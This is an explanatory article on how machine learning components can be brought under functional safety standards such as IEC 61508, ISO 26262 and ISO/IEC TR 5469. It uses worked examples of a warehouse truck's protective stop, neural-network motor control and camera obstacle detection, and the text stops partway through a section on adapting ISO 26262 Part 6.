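# Adapting existing AI to functional safety standards, or building AI for safety-critical use from the start

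## Integrity levels and the two routes for bringing AI under them

Functional safety is the part of a system's overall safety that depends on its electronic and software safety functions working correctly. Engineers practise it wherever a malfunction can injure people, such as in cars, aircraft, railways, power stations, medical devices and factory machinery. Its central standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). That standard and related ones were developed for software that engineers specify in writing and program line by line. In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI), a program instead gets its behaviour from examples. Engineers who want to use machine learning in a safety function have two broad choices. In the adaptation route, they take a general-purpose AI technique and add process, tests and safeguards until it meets a standard.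 In the native route, they develop a technique from the start so that they can demonstrate its safety by means the standards already accept.

### A truck that must stop

ISO/IEC TR 5469, the 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety from the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), includes a worked example of a driverless truck that carries materials around a warehouse. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains the same text. The truck can run into a person, so it has a protective stop. Sensors detect anyone within a set distance, a computer checks the distance, and the motor stops. The protective stop is a safety function, meaning one that must act correctly to prevent or limit a specific harm. The safe state is the condition the safety function puts the machine in when something goes wrong, which in this case is the truck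 standing still.

Most of the truck lies outside the safety function. Its software for navigation, mapping and communication with the fleet manager can fail without injuring anyone, as long as the protective stop works and the other software cannot interfere with it. Functional safety is also only one way to reduce risk, which in this field means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. IEC 61508 puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Limiting the truck to walking pace, for example, reduces the risk before any sensor is added. The protective stop belongs to the second step, which is the only one TR 5469 covers.

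IEC 61508 is generic, and individual industries have their own standards. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists ISO 26262 for road vehicles, IEC 62425 for railway signalling and DO-178C for aircraft software. For factory machines, a Norwegian university text by Lundteigen names ISO 12100 for risk assessment, and IEC 62061 and ISO 13849 for safety functions.

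### Three kinds of failure

The protective stop can fail because a part breaks, for example when a relay sticks or a stray particle flips a bit in the computer's memory. Engineers call this a random hardware failure. They can estimate its rate from the failure records of many identical parts and defend against it with a second relay or computer.

It can also fail because somebody made a mistake. Suppose the engineer who set the stopping distance forgot that a loaded truck needs longer to brake. Then every truck of that model stops too late when it carries a heavy load, and a second computer running the same program would brake too late as well. This is a systematic failure, which TR 5469, following IEC 61508, defines as one that has a deterministic link to its cause and that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or something similar can remove.

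Finally, the truck can hit someone even when its cameras work and its software does what its designers intended, because the detection is not good enough to pick out a person crouching behind a pallet in poor light. This is a functional insufficiency. Engineers came to treat it as a separate problem through their work on driver-assistance systems in cars. *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, a 2023 literature survey by Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, explains that a safety function in these systems can fail because the training of its perception software did not account for the operating conditions it meets.

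IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 cover random hardware failures and systematic failures. ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard on "safety of the intended functionality", covers functional insufficiencies. A car maker that uses learned perception in a safety-related driver-assistance function therefore needs both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, plus any applicable AI standards.

The line between a systematic failure and a functional insufficiency is not sharp. The missed crouching person also fits the definition of a systematic failure, since the same scene produces the same miss and only a redesign fixes it. In practice, the two differ in what a reviewer can find. A reviewer who compares the braking calculation with a correct specification will find the forgotten load. For the crouching person, there may be no written requirement to check the system against, which is usually the case when reviewing machine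 learning.

### Failure limits

The more risk the protective stop must remove, the more reliable it has to be. IEC 61508 expresses this required reliability as a safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4. Each level has a range of permitted failure rates, which the instrument maker PR electronics reproduces as follows.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous mode) | Average probability of failure per demand (low demand mode) |
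|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

The two columns exist because some safety functions rarely have to act. According to Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026), a function in low demand mode has to act at most once a year, one in high demand mode has to act more often, and one in continuous mode keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation.

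The required level for a low-demand function depends on two rates, according to an IEC text quoted in Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is*. The demand rate *d* is how often the dangerous situation arises, and the tolerable hazard rate *h* is how often an accident may follow. The permitted probability of failure per demand is *h/d*. In an invented example, suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor rises dangerously once in ten years (*d* = 0.1 per year) and the operator can tolerate a burst once in 5,000 years (*h* = 0.0002 per year). The shutdown valve may then fail at most 2 in every 1,000 times it is needed (*h/d* = 0.002), which puts it in SIL 2.

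The warehouse truck differs because people cross its path many times a shift. A dangerous failure of the protective stop will therefore endanger someone almost at once, so the failure rate and the hazard rate are practically equal. If the tolerable rate is one collision in 500 years of running, about 4.4 million hours, the stop may fail dangerously at most about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, which is SIL 2 again, this time from the hourly column. The two columns agree at one demand a year, where they meet. A SIL 1 function that fails in one demand out of ten then fails 0.1 times in 8,760 hours, or roughly 10⁻⁵ times per hour.

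For cars, ISO 26262 grades functions from ASIL A to ASIL D (automotive safety integrity level), with D the strictest. Aviation uses design assurance levels from DAL E up to DAL A. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues treat these as equivalents of the SIL scale, but warn that terms, definitions and requirements vary a good deal between the standards, and that aviation does not take IEC 61508 as its reference. The scales therefore correspond in rank, but figures from one should not be converted into another. For the highest levels, SIL 4 and DAL A, the survey gives a dangerous failure rate of around 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one failure in 114,000 years of operation.

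### What a level demands besides a number

The table covers only part of the requirement. The automation company ABB warns its customers that showing that a system meets its SIL is "far more than a quantitative exercise", because the standard also restricts the architecture, including how many independent channels the stop has, and requires what it calls systematic capability. Systematic capability is a grade of confidence that the development process has kept design mistakes out.

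Engineers can put the failure rate of a sticking relay into a calculation, but a programming mistake, such as a forgotten load, has no comparable rate. It causes a failure every time the conditions that trigger it arise. The standards therefore prescribe methods for avoiding and finding such mistakes, and the methods get stricter as the integrity level rises. The National Academies mention more redundancy, more rigorous testing and tighter constraints on design and operation. IEC 61508, for example, recommends a form of test coverage in which the tests must show that each condition in a program's decisions can change the outcome by itself, and the full recommendation is 100 per cent.

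Such a requirement makes sense only for a program made of readable conditions and decisions. For engineers using machine learning, the required methods are at least as big an obstacle as the failure rates.

### Where a neural network gets its behaviour

A neural network is a large arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. For a camera image, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels. The first layer of the network multiplies them by parameters, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. The next layer does the same with the results, and so on until the last layer produces the output, for example a distance for every pixel. To train the network, engineers usually collect examples labelled with the right answer, run them through the formula and compute a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers.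 An algorithm then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples. When the loss stops improving, the engineers freeze the parameters, of which there may be millions or billions, and use the network on unlabelled images.

In a conventional protective stop, a laser scanner measures distances and a line of code cuts the motor if any distance falls below two metres. A reviewer can trace the written requirement to the line that implements it and to the test that exercises that line. In the version that TR 5469 describes, a neural network produces a depth image from camera input, and further software turns the image into a three-dimensional view, checks it for a violation and stops the motor. Everything after the depth image is ordinary software, and engineers can validate it under existing standards. The network, however, contains only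 parameters, and no line in it represents a person, a pallet or two metres.

The choice of training images and loss function took the place of the written requirement. TR 5469 describes several consequences. There are no individual statements to trace from requirement to test. Measures against different hazards can also no longer be separated. If engineers add images of crouching people to fix one weakness, the retrained network may get worse at something it did well before, so they have to check everything again. Tests are less informative too, because most learned models lack a useful property of conventional software, whose structure somewhat resembles that of the problem, so that testing one also gives some information about the other. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues add that code review achieves less when the logic is in the training data.

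A trained network with frozen parameters normally gives the same output for the same input. Its mistakes are therefore more like a design error, such as the forgotten load, than a random hardware failure, such as the sticking relay. However, engineers mostly learn about these mistakes by counting errors over a test set, much as they would count failures in relays.

The National Academies note that an error rate of 5 per cent is excellent on ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, while critical subsystems are supposed to have failure rates below 10⁻⁹. Their committee considers the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The comparison is inexact, because the first rate is per photograph and the second is for dangerous failures per hour, many misclassifications are harmless, and a truck sees the same person in many successive frames. But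 these differences would have to account for a factor of tens of millions to overturn the conclusion. Moreover, even a network that classifies every training image correctly is not guaranteed to classify the next image correctly.

### Usage levels and classes

An AI component that forecasts stock levels does not need the same scrutiny as one that decides when the truck stops. TR 5469 therefore grades the AI's role, which it calls the usage level, separately from the technology.

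| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the truck |
|---|---|---|
| A | Works inside the safety-related system | The depth network in the protective stop |
| B | Helps engineers develop the safety-related system, and stays behind when the product ships | A language tool that searches the requirements for overlooked hazards |
| C | Stands outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A learned route planner that changes how often the stop has to act |
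| D | Has no influence on the safety function, because of strict separation | A stock forecast in a sealed-off partition of the computer |

Levels A and B are each subdivided, with A1 for AI that can make the system's decisions automatically and A2 for AI that cannot. The depth network is at A1 because it can make such decisions. A model that only diagnoses faulty sensors is at A2, though it may deserve a stricter view if safety depends on its diagnosis. B1 and B2 make the same distinction for the function that engineers develop with the AI's help.

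The technology gets a class, and the class depends on what engineers can show about it.

Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review with the existing functional safety standards. One example is a simple linear formula whose parameters an engineer has set by hand. Reviewers can check the engineer's reasons for each value as they would for any other design decision.

Class II covers AI for which existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. TR 5469 places the truck's depth network in this class. An older example in the survey is a SIL 4 railway signalling system from the 1980s, in which an optimisation algorithm produced results and a separate, qualified monitor allowed only the safe ones through.

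Class III is AI for which neither existing standards nor known additional measures are enough. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues give the example of driver assistance in which the human driver remains responsible for watching the system and taking over. Car makers can sell such AI because they do not present it as a safety-critical system.

Usage level and class together determine what an engineer has to do. At levels A to C, Class I technology follows the existing standards, Class II needs its additional set of requirements, and Class III, according to TR 5469, had no known adequate methods at the time of publication. At level D the existing standards are enough for every class, because the safety argument only has to establish the separation. The scheme allows the AI to keep learning in service only at level D. At the other levels, learning has to end before the product leaves development.

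Applying the scheme takes a lot of judgement. A technique such as a neural network or a decision tree has no fixed class, and different parts of a single component can fall into different classes. For example, the C++ libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic are ordinary software and can be in Class I, while the trained model that runs on them is in Class II or III. A Class II rating means that engineers know what sort of evidence to collect. For the truck, the annex of TR 5469 lists properties such as robustness and verifiability, and for one of them it details the kinds of evidence: test plans, statistical analysis, and performance measures per pixel and per image. It sets no thresholds. A manufacturer could collect the evidence and find that the network is not good enough for the required SIL.

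Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues reason in one passage that once a monitor guards an AI component, the monitor is the safety function and the AI drops to usage level C. But their overview table lists the railway system, including its monitor, at level A. An assessor and a manufacturer could therefore both cite the survey and still disagree about how much must be proven about the AI component itself.

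### The two routes

The survey uses the classes to define the two routes. In its closing pages, Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues describe them as two kinds of contribution that the field needs from engineers and researchers. The first shows "how things can be done" by adapting generic, state-of-the-art AI for safety, which moves technology from Class III to Class II or Class I. The second shows "how things should be done" by developing AI from the bottom up that is "natively defined for developing safety-critical systems" and so belongs to Class I from the start.

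On the truck, the adaptation route begins with a general-purpose depth network, perhaps one that scored well on a public benchmark. The engineers did not choose its structure with safety in mind. They specify which images the training data must contain, retrain and test the network, work out where it fails, and add a monitor or restrict where the truck may drive. These steps produce evidence about the network, but its inner workings stay obscure.

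An engineer on the native route starts with the property that must hold, for example that the system never reports an object inside the stopping distance as being outside it. The engineer then looks for a type of model, input and training method that make it possible to demonstrate that property. The resulting model may well be much smaller than the benchmark winner and use a few hundred distance measurements from a scanner instead of millions of pixels from a camera. It may also be less capable and stop the truck more often than necessary.

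The word "should" suggests a preference for the native route, but the survey does not argue for it or give a worked example when drawing the distinction. Elsewhere it describes two possible examples: explicit rules for a platoon of autonomous vehicles, which researchers checked by formal verification (mathematical proof that a stated property holds), and random forests (collections of simple decision trees) for detecting vehicle collisions. Neither resembles the deep networks that made camera perception practical. As of 2023, the native route was more a research direction than a method manufacturers could adopt.

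The difference between the routes is also a matter of degree. The survey's wording allows adaptation to end in Class I as well as Class II. Under TR 5469, engineers may treat a model as Class I if they can analyse and verify its learned parameters after training, even though an algorithm found the values. An ordinary network that wasn't designed for formal proof can therefore qualify if it is small enough for a proof to succeed. The survey's example is Reluplex, a 2017 verification method that researchers applied to a network with 300 nodes. Contemporary deep networks are many orders of magnitude larger, and the survey describes formal verification as limited to networks of moderate size and certain architectures.

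The class depends on what engineers were able to show in the end, and the route depends on when they started planning to show it. Two teams can arrive at the same Class I network even if one designed it for proof and the other only tried a proof afterwards and happened to succeed. The difference matters most to a team that has not started yet, since a team that leaves the proof until the end of the project may discover that its network is too large to verify.

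Both teams also need a property to prove. An engineer can write "no object inside the stopping distance" as an inequality because it is a statement about distances. For a camera that has to recognise people, the corresponding property would have to define what a person looks like in pixels. In an example about a car's camera, TR 5469 lists how to specify a pedestrian's appearance in an image as the first of its open properties, and it responds with a specification of the data set and the labelling policy. Without a better answer, a native design can reach Class I for the scanner but not for the camera.

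## How to decide which route a function can take

Whether engineers can write down a property, such as the scanner's stopping distance, is the third of five questions for choosing a route. If they can, the native route is possible but not necessarily the right choice. The questions are best asked in order because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary.

| Question | Favours the native route | Favours the adaptation route |
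|---|---|---|
| 1. What integrity level does the hazard analysis assign? | A high level | A low level, or none |
| 2. Can the AI stay out of the safety function? | No | Yes |
| 3. Can engineers write down correct behaviour for every input? | Yes | No |
| 4. Is there a check much simpler than the task, and a safe state? | No | Yes |
| 5. How many inputs are there, and how large a model does the task need? | Few inputs, small model | Many inputs, large model |

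A function can take neither route if the required safety level is high, the AI has to be inside the safety function, nobody can specify the AI's behaviour, and no simple check exists.

### Rating the hazard

Engineers rate the hazard before they choose the technology. Under ISO 26262 they go through the functions of a vehicle system and ask what happens on the road if one is lost, too strong, too weak, reversed or stuck. The US road safety agency NHTSA (2020) analyzed the accelerator control of electric cars this way and derived 7 safety goals, which are requirements for the whole vehicle, and 202 more detailed requirements for the system.

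Each hazard gets three grades for a given driving situation:

| Grade | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare situation | At least 99% of drivers can avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% of driving time | At least 90% can |
| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | 1 to 10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% can |
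| 4 | – | Over 10% of driving time | – |

ISO 26262 has a lookup table for the combinations, but adding the three grades gives the same result. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management (QM).

Suppose an electric car accelerates although the driver has not pressed the pedal. In town, where most cars spend more than a tenth of their time (E4), the car may kill a pedestrian (S3), and few drivers could stop it in time (C3). The sum is 10, so the rating is ASIL D. If the car is waiting at a red light with the driver's foot firmly on the brake, nearly every driver could hold it, which might justify C1 and ASIL B. The safety goal takes the highest rating of any situation, so it is ASIL D. These grades are illustrative, and another team might choose different ones.

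The level affects the choice of route because of ISO 26262's requirements for software. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the chip maker Infineon and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS, points out that the standard sets no failure rate for software. Instead, it prescribes methods such as coding guidelines, static analysis and fault injection. At QM or ASIL A, a manufacturer can make a reasonable case for an adapted network based on good data and thorough tests. At ASIL D, the manufacturer has to replace a long list of methods that assume readable code, and a proof is a much stronger replacement than a test score.

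### Keeping the AI out, or giving it a share

If a conventional laser scanner stops the warehouse truck and the AI only plans routes, the engineers can use almost any general-purpose model and focus on separating it from the scanner. They give up whatever the AI would have added to the safety function, and they have to pay for the scanner.

When AI cannot be kept out of a safety function, ISO 26262 allows engineers to split a requirement between two elements and develop one or both to a lower level, which is called ASIL decomposition. A requirement at ASIL D can become B plus B, C plus A, or D plus QM. For unintended acceleration, one element could calculate the motor's torque while another compares it with the pedal position and cuts the power if the torque is too high. Each element must be able to meet the safety requirement alone. Engineers write a level B reduced from D as B(D), because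 integrating the two elements remains an ASIL D task. The limits on random hardware failures also stay at D for the pair.

The split is justified only if the two elements are unlikely to fail at the same time, so they must be sufficiently independent. A failure in one must not cause a failure in the other, and no single cause may disable both. A shared power supply breaks this condition, and so does a mistake in a specification that both teams used.

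If an ASIL D requirement is split into D plus QM, the conventional element must meet the whole requirement, and the AI is again effectively outside the safety function. Splitting it into B plus B is more tempting because two networks at ASIL B look easier to build than one at ASIL D.

### Two networks that make the same mistakes

Engineers have known for decades that programs developed separately can still fail together. In a NASA-funded experiment published in 1986, Knight and Leveson had programmers write independent versions of a missile detection program. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. *Towards Identifying and Closing Gaps in Assurance of Autonomous Road Vehicles*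 (2020) calls the correlation a robust result, replicated in experiments for the nuclear industry and others.

AI-written programs have the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with twelve models and 224 programming problems. A majority vote among programs from five models gave less than half the reliability gain it would have given if their failures had been independent.

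*Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) describes a common confusion between independent development and design diversity. Two teams that never speak to each other can still make the same design choices, because nothing forces them to differ. Differences are also harder to impose on neural networks, since much of their design comes from the architecture, the data and the training algorithm rather than from explicit decisions.

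How much this matters depends on the correlation between the errors, written ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 when both networks always fail together. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) derive a simple approximation. If each network fails with a small probability *p*, the probability that both fail on the same input is about

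ρ*p* + *p*²

If two networks each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle one time in a million. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, both miss about 600 obstacles in a million, so the second network catches 40 per cent of the first network's misses instead of 99.9 per cent. Even at a correlation of 0.01, both miss 11 in a million.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation for pairs of small networks that classified handwritten letters and tiny photographs. When both networks learned from the same data, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.74, and using different architectures or starting parameters hardly changed it. Training the networks on separate data lowered it to between 0.57 and 0.66, but also reduced accuracy. A training method that penalised shared errors could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual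 networks worse.

Good combined accuracy is not evidence that two networks are independent. In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020), two identical networks each learned from half of 60,000 images, and together they reached a true positive rate of 99.57 per cent, against 99.58 per cent with the full set. The paper presents this as a promising way forward. But the rate does not measure how many of the remaining errors the two networks shared, which a decomposition depends on.

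The correlation also varied with the networks' confidence. Gottschalk and colleagues measured values between 0.23 and 0.45 for the images on which the pair was least confident, and close to 1 for those on which it was most confident. That most confident group probably contains few errors, but neither a second network nor a check on the first network's confidence would reveal them.

These were toy problems with error rates far above anything acceptable in a car, so the exact values do not carry over. But the results do put the burden of proof on whoever claims independence. The same authors calculate that showing the correlation is low enough takes roughly as much data as testing the pair directly.

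Different sensors are a better basis for a split. Networks given views of three-dimensional digits from different directions made less correlated errors, though the errors were still too correlated for the full benefit. A camera and a radar differ more than two views of a digit do, and if conventional software processes the radar signal, the two elements do not share a training method either. Engineers would still have to look for common causes of failure, such as heavy snow.

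Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues note that two diverse networks can give different answers even when neither has a fault, because their training data or rounding differed. A comparator that treats every disagreement as a failure will then stop the machine unnecessarily.

### Specification, check and size

If engineers can write down the correct output for every input within the operational design domain (the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work), the function can in principle take the native route. In driver assistance and autonomous driving, they usually cannot. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues describe a gap between the function people intend and the one engineers manage to specify, often through examples that include only a small proportion of unusual cases. The adaptation route is designed for functions that engineers cannot fully specify.

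Adaptation also suits functions whose outputs are easy to check. For example, it is hard to find the best order for trains through a junction, but easy to confirm that no two trains have permission to enter the same stretch of track. A small, conventional program can do this check, and engineers can qualify it under existing standards. The AI that proposes the order can then be as complicated as they like. If the check is nearly as difficult as the task, it needs a second AI, so adding it gains nothing.

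The system also needs a safe fallback for when the check rejects an answer. A train can stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and for this case the standard ASTM F3269 describes a monitor that can hand control to a simpler recovery function. False alarms matter too, because an unnecessary emergency stop can endanger people, and Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues warn that frequent ones can create new hazards for the whole system.

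The number of inputs determines how much of the input space engineers can cover. Four inputs, each divided into 100 steps, give 100 million combinations, which a computer can test in about 28 hours at one millisecond each. These tests miss values between the steps, but formal verification can cover them if the network is small. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs and about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible combinations, too many to test.

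Image tasks also tend to need large models. Gottschalk and colleagues used networks with two or three main layers to sort photographs of 32 by 32 pixels into ten categories, and the best average accuracy was about 72 per cent. They were not trying to get the highest possible accuracy, but a network small enough for a complete proof is unlikely to recognise images accurately enough.

### Electric motor control

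In an electric motor, a magnetic field turns the rotor. To produce the right torque, the controller needs the rotor's angle at every moment, which a physical sensor normally measures. Scholz and colleagues replaced this sensor at higher speeds with a neural network to save cost, complexity and space. The network estimates the sine and cosine of the angle from four signals, two derived from the motor's currents and two from its voltages.

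**Integrity level.** The white paper gives no ASIL for the estimate. In a simple motor, torque falls with the cosine of the angle error, so an error of 3 degrees reduces torque by about 0.1 per cent, 90 degrees eliminates it and 180 degrees reverses it. A large enough error could therefore cause unintended acceleration. Unless another element prevents this, the network inherits ASIL D from the example above.

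The manufacturer could keep AI out of this safety function by keeping the physical sensor, but would then lose the saving from replacing it with the network. Because the reason for using AI here is economic, the manufacturer should compare the cost of assuring the network with the price of the sensor.

**Specification.** Engineers can specify the correct behaviour because the rotor has a true angle that a sensor on a test bench can measure. To find the permissible error, Scholz and colleagues added angle errors in a simulation and checked whether deviations in the motor's speed stayed within limits on size (2 per cent) and duration (10 milliseconds). Constant errors between −10 and −5 degrees were acceptable at the loads they examined, and they chose ±3 degrees to leave a margin. The loads went up to only 0.004 newton metres, roughly the effect of a 40-gram weight on a one-centimetre lever.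 They acknowledge that their test motor does not represent a full automotive system, and a car maker would have to repeat the analysis.

**Check and safe state.** Two simple checks are that the squares of the sine and cosine add up to one and that the estimate does not jump, since a rotor at 6,000 revolutions per minute moves only 3.6 degrees in a tenth of a millisecond. But an estimate that is always 20 degrees off passes both. A second estimate, calculated from the currents and voltages with a conventional formula, would rely on the same current sensors as the network, so one drifting sensor could make both estimates wrong. A better check compares the power drawn from the battery with the speed of the wheels, which gives an approximate torque without using the estimated angle. Cutting the current is a safe state in a car park but not on a motorway, where a sudden loss of drive is a hazard.

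**Inputs and size.** Four signals are few enough for a thorough search, and the white paper's network is meant to run on an embedded microcontroller, so it has to be small. If the network also uses earlier samples of each signal, it has more inputs, but still far fewer than a camera would provide.

The answers point to the native route, ideally with the battery check alongside. An engineer could state the requirement as an inequality over a range of currents and voltages and design the network to make that inequality provable. The proof would depend on a mathematical model of the motor, because the inequality involves the true angle for inputs that nobody has measured. Engineers would have to validate that model against real motors.

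Scholz and colleagues chose measures from the adaptation route. They disturbed the test inputs in seven ways and counted how often the estimate stayed within 3 degrees. It did so more than 95 per cent of the time under wrong amplification, noise, short disturbances, missing values and frozen values. Constant offsets and time shifts could cause larger errors, although the time shifts were longer than is usual in real systems.

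The 95 per cent target is assumed rather than derived from the hazard. If the controller takes 10,000 estimates a second, 500 of them can be outside the tolerance without missing the target. Scattered errors may do no harm, since a single bad estimate hardly affects a heavy rotor. But the 500 errors could also be consecutive, lasting 50 milliseconds in every second, which would exceed the 10-millisecond limit from the simulation.

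They also tested four detectors meant to flag inputs unlike the training data. The best detector for constant offsets, which a drifting sensor produces, flagged about 65 per cent of samples at the largest offset and about 3 per cent when nothing was wrong. None of the detectors fully met the criteria for the disturbances that degraded the network, and they recommend combining detectors with other checks at system level. This result is useful to the white paper's readers because it rules out a monitor that many teams would otherwise rely on.

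### Camera detection of obstacles

If a driverless car overlooks a pedestrian in town, the failure is rated S3 and E4, and C3 because nobody is there to take over, which makes it ASIL D. If an emergency braking function misses a pedestrian in a car with a driver, the driver is in roughly the same situation as without the function. The more serious malfunction may be braking hard when the motorway ahead is clear and a lorry is behind. The same camera and network can therefore have different ASILs in different products.

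The warehouse truck can keep AI out of its safety function because it moves slowly and can stop for anything the laser scanner detects. A car at 100 kilometres per hour cannot brake for every drifting plastic bag, so it has to recognise what is in front of it. Nobody can write a specification that defines, in terms of pixels, what a pedestrian looks like.

Camera detection differs from motor control most in how hard its output is to check. A monitor could confirm that the network has overlooked nobody only by finding people itself. The car's next action is much simpler to check. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues, for example, cite formally verified rules for overtaking, which can serve as a safety envelope that the car must not leave. But such rules work from a list of surrounding objects, so the check doesn't cover a pedestrian missing from that list. It needs a separate source of information,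 such as a radar or laser scanner that measures free space ahead.

The camera network has millions of input pixels and a large model, so it can only take the adaptation route, and an independent sensor has to meet a substantial share of the requirement. This can be enough in some applications. For example, the survey lists an ASIL D collision-avoidance system that combines a neural network with a safety monitor in Class II (acceptable with additional measures). If no independent sensor can meet that share and the manufacturer cannot restrict the operating conditions, the network remains in Class III, for which no known measures are sufficient.

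### When a person supervises the system

A manufacturer can still sell a Class III system by making a person responsible for supervising it, as in current driver assistance.

People can be an effective compensating measure when they have time. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues give the example of a language tool that searches requirements for hazards while a safety expert verifies its proposals, which puts the tool in Class II. The expert can spend a day on a difficult case, but a driver at 100 kilometres per hour who takes three seconds to understand the situation travels more than 80 metres in that time.

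The driver also gets little help in knowing when to act. A handover warning works only if the system detects that it has reached its limits, and a network that misses an obstacle with high confidence gives no warning. Gottschalk and colleagues observe that fatal accidents involving autopilots have begun in situations people would not consider critical. The survey lists cognitive overload, poor oversight and reaction time as limits on human supervision.

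Crash investigations support this concern. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. A paid operator sat at the wheel solely to supervise the system, but investigators found that she had been distracted by her phone throughout the trip. One crash cannot show how often supervision fails, and attentive drivers presumably prevent many accidents that are never recorded. But this crash does show that training and payment do not guarantee attention. Supervision also gets harder as the AI improves, because the driver has less to do between failures.

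Better explanations might help in slower settings. The survey describes decision trees that would show a pilot why an AI co-pilot made a decision, so that the pilot could overrule it. The pilot would still have to read the explanation, understand it and react in time. For a function at ASIL D, human supervision lets a company sell a product before either route works, but it should not count as a third way of meeting the standard.

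### How the decision goes wrong

The most direct mistake is to lower the integrity level until the AI can meet it. Suppose a team rates the missed pedestrian at ASIL D but has evidence to support only ASIL B. It redefines the situation as "pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van at dusk", which happens in less than a tenth of driving time, so the exposure rating falls from E4 to E3. It then assumes an attentive driver, which lowers the controllability rating from C3 to C2. The sum falls from 10 to 8 and the function is now ASIL B, although the car is just as likely to kill someone. ISO 26262 explicitly requires that splitting situations more finely not lower the level improperly.

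Legitimate ways to lower the level change the vehicle or its use. A shuttle limited to walking pace causes less severe injuries, and one that runs on a fenced track meets fewer pedestrians. A reviewer can test a claimed reduction by asking what would be different on the road. A claim that the driver will be attentive needs evidence in particular, because automation makes drivers less attentive and a manufacturer can foresee that some will look away.

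Teams also go wrong by choosing the model first. A team that starts with the best network on a public benchmark has already settled the network's size, and may find out a year later that the function had four inputs and a provable specification. Other teams make the opposite mistake. They set out to build a provable camera network and end up proving something easier, such as that small changes in brightness do not change the output. That property is useful, but it does not show that the network detects pedestrians, because a network that ignores every pedestrian also has it.

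Acceptance limits can stop matching the requirement in the same way. When Scholz and colleagues converted their network for the microcontroller, they allowed an additional error of 1 degree, which corresponds to about 0.017 in the sine and cosine outputs. They also proposed a limit of 0.005 on the mean squared error. The square root of 0.005 is about 0.07, which corresponds to at least 4 degrees, so a network could meet this limit while far exceeding the 1-degree allowance. Their own network had a mean squared error of only 0.0000029, so the mismatch did not affect it. A less accurate network could have used up the whole 3-degree tolerance in the conversion alone and still met the limit on mean squared error.

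## Adapting the development process to a learned model

A team on the adaptation route starts with a standard written for hand-coded software. Before training anything, the team has to decide what each requirement means for a network. Some apply unchanged, some need a new interpretation, and others lose their meaning because they refer to things a trained model does not have, such as variable names.

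### Sorting the requirements of ISO 26262

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) goes through the requirements in Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, one at a time. It examines how each would apply to a trained model and proposes a change or an addition wherever there is a gap. The paper uses the 2011 edition, which ISO has since replaced, so its counts of requirements are out of date, but its method is still useful to a team that has to adapt its own standard.

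Part 6 follows the V-model. On the way down the V, engineers turn safety requirements into an architecture, then into designs for individual software units, and then into code. On the way up, they test the units, test the assembled software, and check the result against the safety requirements. Part 6 lists 83 methods for these steps, and how strongly it recommends each one depends on the ASIL.

| Outcome for a neural network | Examples | Reason |
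|---|---|---|
| Applies | Range checks, interface tests, tests of memory and computing time | Engineers can do these without looking inside the unit |
| Needs reinterpretation | Written safety requirements, inspection, fault injection, structural coverage | The purpose still makes sense, but the usual technique does not fit |
| Loses its meaning | No reuse of variable names, limited use of pointers, no recursion | The rule concerns how a programmer writes code |

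Some of the verdicts are debatable. Salay and Czarnecki rule out back-to-back tests, which compare a design model with the code that implements it, but Scholz and colleagues made a very similar comparison when they converted their motor-control network to run on the microcontroller.

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, assessed the standard's 34 methods for individual software units and found that about 40 per cent did not apply to a learned model at all. Many others applied without changes, but these were highly recommended mostly at the lower ASILs, so the methods fit learned models least well at the highest ASILs, where the standard is strictest.

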